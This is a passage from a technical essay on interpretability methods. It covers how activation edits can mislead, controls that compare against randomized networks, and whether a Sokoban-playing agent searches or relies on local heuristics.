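The second activation is now above 0, so the model writes "are". The model never uses the subject's gender to decide whether the verb is plural, but the edit makes it seem to, because the mapping combines a direction that has no effect on the output with one that controls it. Replacing both activations with those for "woman" gives (2, −1), so the verb stays "is".

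Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature* and found examples in real models. In Pythia 1B, a trained linear mapping let the subject's gender change the verb in this way. In Llama 3.1 8B, another mapping appeared to find the carry in two-digit addition. But when they removed the two dimensions it had found, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, down from 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use those dimensions to add, although other components may have compensated for the loss.

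Keeping activations in their normal range doesn't fully solve the problem, because a parasite feature may move them to a point that the model reaches on other inputs. Researchers also disagree about when such an edit is misleading. Makelov and colleagues objected to edits that use directions with no effect on the output, and Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along such directions. Sutter and colleagues instead emphasize whether the two directions are causally unrelated when the model runs normally.

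Plan edits could go wrong in the same way. The unused direction might hold a future word that a probe can read, while the other direction promotes that word directly. Most edits in this field leave less room for this error than a trained mapping does. Bush and colleagues trained their probes only to read the Sokoban agent's future moves, not to change them. The probes also learned from ordinary games and then worked in levels built for the experiment, which is some evidence of the generalization that Geiger, Harding and Icard ask for. Patching all the activations at a token needs no mapping. Choosing the best layer, feature or strength after seeing the results is a mild form of fitting the edit to those results, so experimenters should make these choices on separate cases.

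### Comparing with randomized networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some regions of its brain seemed to respond, because the standard analysis they used tested a great many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has a similar problem. In one demonstration, they gave 300 movie-review sentences to a language model with random weights, and a probe still did better than chance at predicting whether each sentence was positive or negative.

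They propose running every analysis on networks that can't contain the mechanism in question. An experimenter might randomize all the weights, randomize one block of layers, rotate the activations at random, or use a copy of the network from early in training. If the effect in the trained network is larger than in all of B randomized ones, the p-value is

p = 1 / (B + 1)

so 20 randomized networks are enough to get below 0.05 (1/21 ≈ 0.048).

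Jacopin applied this control to an edit. In the trained Gemma 2 2B, injecting a feature for "around" raised the word's probability by a factor of about ten million. In copies with random or shuffled weights, the same procedure never raised it more than a hundredfold. The effect therefore depends on structure that Gemma learned in training. This is still weak evidence of planning, because a network with random weights can't even write a sentence. A better comparison would be a trained network that does the task about as well without planning, though researchers would first have to establish that it doesn't plan.

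Jacopin also registered the criteria for success before running the experiments. One of them, that no random edit raise the target word's probability more than tenfold, was badly chosen. Many random edits exceeded this limit for common words such as "that", even though the probability never rose above 0.007%. Because the criteria were registered, Jacopin had to report the failure and explain the change to an absolute limit. The failure also shows why reports should give actual probabilities, since even a 200-fold increase may have no effect on what the model writes.

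### How to read a failed edit

Méloux and colleagues see redundancy, such as a second copy of a plan, as a deeper problem than chance findings. It is one of several reasons why an edit can fail even though the network has a plan:

| Possible reason | What to try |
|---|---|
| Another copy of the plan guides the network | Edit or block all known copies together |
| The edited feature doesn't represent the plan | Patch all the activations at that place |
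| The edit is too weak or too strong | Test a range of strengths |
| The network replans | Decode the plan a few steps later, and repeat the edit |
| Contradictory information remains | Rewrite the whole plan consistently |
| Something else outweighs the plan | Check whether the planned action became more likely |

These checks can point to different causes. If a probe reads the new route right after the edit but the old one two moves later, the network has probably replanned. If the probe keeps reading the new route but the agent doesn't follow it, the probe may be reading information that the agent doesn't use, or a second copy of the plan may be controlling its moves.

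Researchers can easily choose the wrong feature to edit. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers who test the wrong match between variables and activations can miss a causal structure that is present. Jacopin describes a case in which edits were supposed to suppress features for the original rhyme. At the last token of the prompt, where the edits worked, those features were inactive in all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. Setting an inactive feature to a negative value removes nothing and only adds a push in the opposite direction, so the experiments never tested what happens when a planned rhyme word is suppressed at that token. Checking that a feature is active before suppressing it would catch this mistake.

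A software bug may also explain a result. Jacopin patched prompts with their own activations, which should change nothing, and confirmed that it didn't. In an early version of the code, another patch that should have had no effect did have one, which revealed a bug. A patch that should work is just as useful a check. In Qwen3-32B, Ma and Rui could redirect the rhyme by patching the first line's last word, so the method can't be the reason that patching at the line break failed.

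Finally, a failed edit is informative only if the experiment was large enough. If an edit never works in 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), because

(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

With 200 attempts, the limit falls to about 1.5%. Several samples from the same prompt are weaker evidence than samples from different prompts, since they may all fail for the same reason. The best explanation is that there is no plan when a large experiment fails, the same method works elsewhere in the network, and edits to every likely copy of the plan also fail. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the kinds of plan those edits could have changed.

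## Could an edit tell search from a bundle of heuristics?

When an experimenter writes a new route into the Sokoban agent and the agent follows it, we learn that the route controls the agent. We don't learn how the network normally arrives at a route. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues define *search* as a process that

1. generates several possible plans, which may be incomplete,
2. evaluates their predicted outcomes, and
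3. selects the plan with the highest value.

The definition allows a network to evaluate plans with rules of thumb or a rough model of the game, as long as it chooses between competing plans based on their predicted outcomes.

An edit that writes in a plan bypasses the network's own process for generating and selecting plans, because the experimenter has already done both. The edit would work equally well on a network with a *stored policy*, which recalls a route for each familiar kind of level and follows the active one. It would also work on a network with thousands of local rules that each mark a single square, if the marks usually join up into a route. To tell these networks apart, an experimenter has to edit whatever produces the plan or chooses between plans.

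### How far can simple rules go?

Language models seem to do arithmetic with a large collection of simple rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They concluded that the models had neither learned a general procedure, like the written subtraction that children learn, nor memorized the answers.

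Researchers used activation patching to find the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for arithmetic. The answer emerges in the MLPs of the model's second half, where about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough for each of the four operations. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. They matched 91% of the important neurons to patterns of this kind.

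Together, such rules can produce an exact answer that none of them computes alone. Suppose a second rule promotes numbers ending in 8 and a third promotes numbers from 140 to 160 (both made up). The correct answer, 158, is the only number that all three rules promote.

Two ablation experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers zeroed all the neurons for one pattern. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. In the second, they chose neurons for each problem from all the patterns it fit. Removing these lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons for patterns the problem didn't fit. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, so the rules don't seem to have replaced an earlier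 mechanism.

The experiments show that the models need these neurons. They are weaker evidence that the models use no more general procedure, since the researchers defined the patterns themselves and some neurons fit none of them. These models also read a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes a digit-by-digit method hard to learn.

OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in Othello, is a closer comparison with Sokoban. Nikankin and colleagues cite it as another network that relies on many heuristics. It represents the board internally, and when experimenters edit this representation, it predicts moves that are legal on the edited board. In 2024, other researchers examined how it computes the board and the legal moves, and found many rules tied to particular squares. For example, 610 neurons each detect, almost perfectly, local patterns that make one particular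 move legal. Removing such a neuron in the middle layers lowered that move's probability by 1.5% on average and hardly affected other moves. Some rules give wrong results that later layers correct. The researchers could not rule out that the network also uses a more compact algorithm.

Editing OthelloGPT's internal representation of the board has the predicted effect, so the representation passes the kind of test that researchers apply to plans. Yet the network seems to build that representation from local rules. A successful plan edit in Sokoban is therefore no evidence against the network using a bundle of heuristics.

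### Three readings of the same kind of agent

Bush and colleagues think their Sokoban agent has learned a parallel, bidirectional search. When they decoded its plan after each tick, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and several grew during the same tick. When the plan sent two boxes to the same target, the agent later redirected one. It also dropped routes that were open to the box but impossible for the agent, for example because the agent couldn't get behind the box to push it. These are selected examples from levels the researchers built by hand.

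Bush and colleagues also changed the board mid-level. In all five examples they show, the agent formed a new plan after a wall appeared across its planned route. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched in only three of five examples. They suggest that the agent treats some routes as complete and stops searching. The suppression between rival routes described earlier could also explain this, because an established route would keep a new one from becoming active.

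In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that their own agent, which has the same design, does not search. They found no sign that the network represents a value for each plan or represents several plans at once, and no relation between the time it needs and the work done by a standard search algorithm. They thought the rest of their evidence was consistent with both search and a network that uses heuristics to refine its plan.

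Their path-channel study, which examined the same network, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Taufeeque and colleagues now call the agent a learned optimizer of the kind that Hubinger and colleagues had warned about. They list four components of a search algorithm and find a counterpart for each in the network:

- a representation of states
- a transition model, which predicts where each action leads
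- a rule for deciding which possibilities to explore next
- a value function for choosing a plan

They also observed two routes for the same box active at once, which removes one of the 2024 study's reasons for doubt.

The disagreement is now mainly about the value function. If a plan's value is defined as the strength of its activations, the network always selects the plan with the highest value, because the strongest plan suppresses the others no matter what made it strong. To show that the network chooses plans by their outcomes, researchers need a measure of value that doesn't depend on which plan wins, such as whether the plan reaches the target or how many steps it takes.

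The wall edits described earlier are good evidence of evaluation by the first measure, since they show that the network's plan depends on whether a path is blocked. The evidence is poor by the second measure, because the network chose the longer of two routes when the experimenters gave that route a head start. Taufeeque and colleagues call this departure from the training reward benign. The agent seems to search for a route that works, but there is little evidence that it searches for the best one. Whether the agent is an optimizer depends on how strictly we read Hubinger and colleagues' requirement that the objective be explicitly represented.

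### Better plans with more time

A network that searches should benefit from extra time. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues forced their agent to stand still for six steps at the start of each level, which raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. The success rate declined slightly with more than 16 of these *thinking steps*. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

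The plan itself also improves as the agent thinks. When Bush and colleagues gave their agent five thinking steps, or 15 ticks, the decoded plan predicted its later behavior better as the ticks went on. They also varied the length of the corridor in the levels where the agent tends to block the entrance with a box. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one at 6 squares, two at 10 and three at 14.

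The agent sometimes gains time without help by *pacing*, which means walking in a circle without touching a box. This costs reward, so training should have eliminated it unless it had a benefit. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles in medium-difficulty levels and report several signs that they give the network time to plan:

- Most cycles begin within the first five steps of a level, and six thinking steps eliminate about 75% of the early ones.
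- Plans are worse than usual when a cycle begins, with an F1 score of 51 out of 100 compared with 68 at similar moments outside cycles.
- During cycles, the score rises by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 otherwise.
- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

They also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These agents replaced many of their cycles with standing still.

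This is strong evidence that the agent uses the time to improve its plan, but weak evidence of search. A collection of local rules that repeatedly adjusts a single route would also do better with more ticks. Any process that extends a path a few squares at a time would produce the corridor results, whether or not it compares the path with an alternative.

The comparison with a standard search algorithm is also inconclusive. A\* keeps a list of partial solutions and always extends the one with the lowest estimated total length. The number of positions it examines measures how much searching a level requires. This number barely correlated with the thinking time the agent needed, which Taufeeque and colleagues count as evidence against search. But A\* examines one position at a time, while the agent can extend many routes in the same tick. The time a parallel search takes would depend more on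 the length of the solution than on the number of alternatives, and the levels that required more thinking time did tend to have longer solutions. The result therefore counts against a search that works like A\*, but not against the parallel search that Bush and colleagues describe.

### Four edits on one level

More informative edits would change what produces or selects the plan. Consider this level, where X is a wall, P the agent, B the only box left to move and T its target:

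```
XXXXXXXXX
XXXXXX..X
XX......X
XX..B.X.X
XX.XP.X.X
X..XXXX.X
X......TX
XXXXXXXXX
```

The box can take two main routes. The right-hand route goes one square up, three right and four down. The left-hand route goes two left, three down and five right. Including the agent's walking, the right-hand route takes 12 steps and the left-hand one 16. Suppose the network represents both and normally takes the right-hand route. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts if we edit the network and leave the actual board unchanged.

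| Edit | Search | Stored policy | Bundle of heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the predicted outcome of the right-hand route | Goes left once that route has the higher value | Goes right | May go left, but at no predictable point |
| Insert an internal wall that makes the right-hand route impossible | Goes left | Goes right or gets confused | Goes left if a rule covers that wall |
| Erase the right-hand route while both are active | Goes left | Goes right again or has no plan | Goes left |
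| Make upward pushes fail in the network's model | Goes left | Goes right | Depends on how many rules the edit reaches |

**Lowering the outcome.** In Taufeeque and colleagues' version of the game, each step costs 0.1 points, so the right-hand route is worth 0.4 points more (ignoring the discount on later rewards). If the network ranks routes by this reward, lowering the right-hand route's value by 0.3 should not change the agent's choice, but lowering it by 0.5 should send the agent left. If we rebuild the level so that the left-hand route takes two more steps, the agent should switch once the reduction exceeds 0.6. A bundle of heuristics might also switch, but there is no reason to expect its switching point to depend on the length of the left-hand route. This test requires a separate value for each route, which nobody has found in this agent.

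An experimenter could insert a wall by writing the activations that normally mark one onto a floor square, repeating the edit at every tick because the network receives the board again each time. A good place for it is the floor square in the top right corner, which the box never crosses but where the agent has to stand to push the box down. A search that models pushing would drop the right-hand route, while a rule that only checks the box's path would not. A wall in the right-hand corridor itself would not be very informative, since a simple rule that stops paths at walls would also send the agent left. The network may have learned a separate rule for squares where the agent must stand, so experimenters would need to test many kinds of indirect obstacle, including some that were rare in training. As a control, a wall in the bottom left corner, where the agent stands only for the left-hand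 route, should leave its choice unchanged.

Taufeeque and colleagues did the reverse of this edit by making a wall's negative signal positive, and Bush and colleagues added real walls. Neither experiment distinguishes search from a rule about blocked paths.

**Erasing a route** mainly tests for a stored policy, which has no second route to fall back on. In Bush and colleagues' route edits, the agent usually found most of the long route without help, which is hard to explain if it only recalls one route for each level. This result doesn't separate search from a bundle of heuristics, because a path built by local rules would also take over once the competing path was erased.

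The agent's kernels encode the rule that an upward push leads to the square above. An experimenter could change this rule by cutting the connections that continue a path after an upward push, including those that let it turn. In this level, only routes on the right need an upward push, and only the left-hand route needs a leftward push. A network that searches with these kernels should therefore go left after the edit. A bundle of heuristics might still go right, because other rules could favor a route on the right for reasons such as its length. If the experimenter instead cuts the connections for leftward pushes, the searching network should still go right. This second edit also checks for general damage.

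The weight edits that Taufeeque and colleagues report don't test this, because none of them changes where a particular push leads.

### Do the two explanations compete?

The online essay *The Heuristics Hypothesis* defines a heuristic as a local, simple function that a network learns from its training data, with later layers using the results of earlier ones. A network can search using heuristics of this kind. If local rules extend paths, prune the ones that hit walls and keep the strongest, we could say that these rules carry out a search. A computer running A\* also consists of simple parts, none of which searches. The essay argues that a bag of such heuristics is a useful model of what neural networks compute, and adds that this does not rule out some form of search.

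Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "heuristic" means. The number patterns in Nikankin and colleagues' models come close to heuristics in the narrower sense introduced at the start, since they lead directly to likely answers. The Sokoban agent's extension kernels are also local rules, but they don't fit that sense because they use a prediction of where a push will take the box.

How the network behaves on levels unlike those it trained on is a factual question, whatever we call its computation. A search should work on any layout its transition model covers, given enough time and memory. A stored policy should fail on unfamiliar layouts, and a bundle of heuristics should fail wherever its rules combine badly.

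The Sokoban agents perform well enough that a stored policy is very unlikely. Bush and colleagues found that their agent still planned routes when the board had five or six boxes instead of four, and even when they removed the agent from the board. Taufeeque and colleagues' network, with the replacement output stage described earlier, solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training levels in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 that were no larger. One of the larger levels required 128 thinking steps.

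This is weaker evidence against a bundle of heuristics. The network applies the same kernels to every square, so a rule it learns in one part of the board automatically works in all the others. Nothing guarantees this in OthelloGPT, where many neurons are specific to one square. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* also predicts that networks will handle new cases when they can combine their heuristics in new ways.

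The models' failures may be more revealing. In the arithmetic study, the problems that Llama got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but the neurons' combined push toward the right answer was slightly weaker. We would expect this from rules that add up to an answer without checking it. Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which their agent keeps trying to put two boxes onto the same target until time runs out. A thorough search would reject that plan, but one with a limited memory or a poor value function might not, so this kind of failure doesn't settle the question either.

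Combining the transition-rule edit with new layouts would make a stronger test. An experimenter could edit the network's internal transition rule so that upward pushes fail, run the network on several hundred unfamiliar levels, and use an ordinary solver to find the best route in each level with and without upward pushes. The useful levels are those where the two solutions differ. On these, a network that searches for the shortest route should mostly follow the solution without upward pushes, while a stored policy should keep following the original solution where it can. If the agent found routes that worked without upward pushes but were often longer than necessary, this would suggest that it searches for any working route. A bundle of heuristics should follow the new solution in some layouts and not in others, depending on which of its rules the edit affected.
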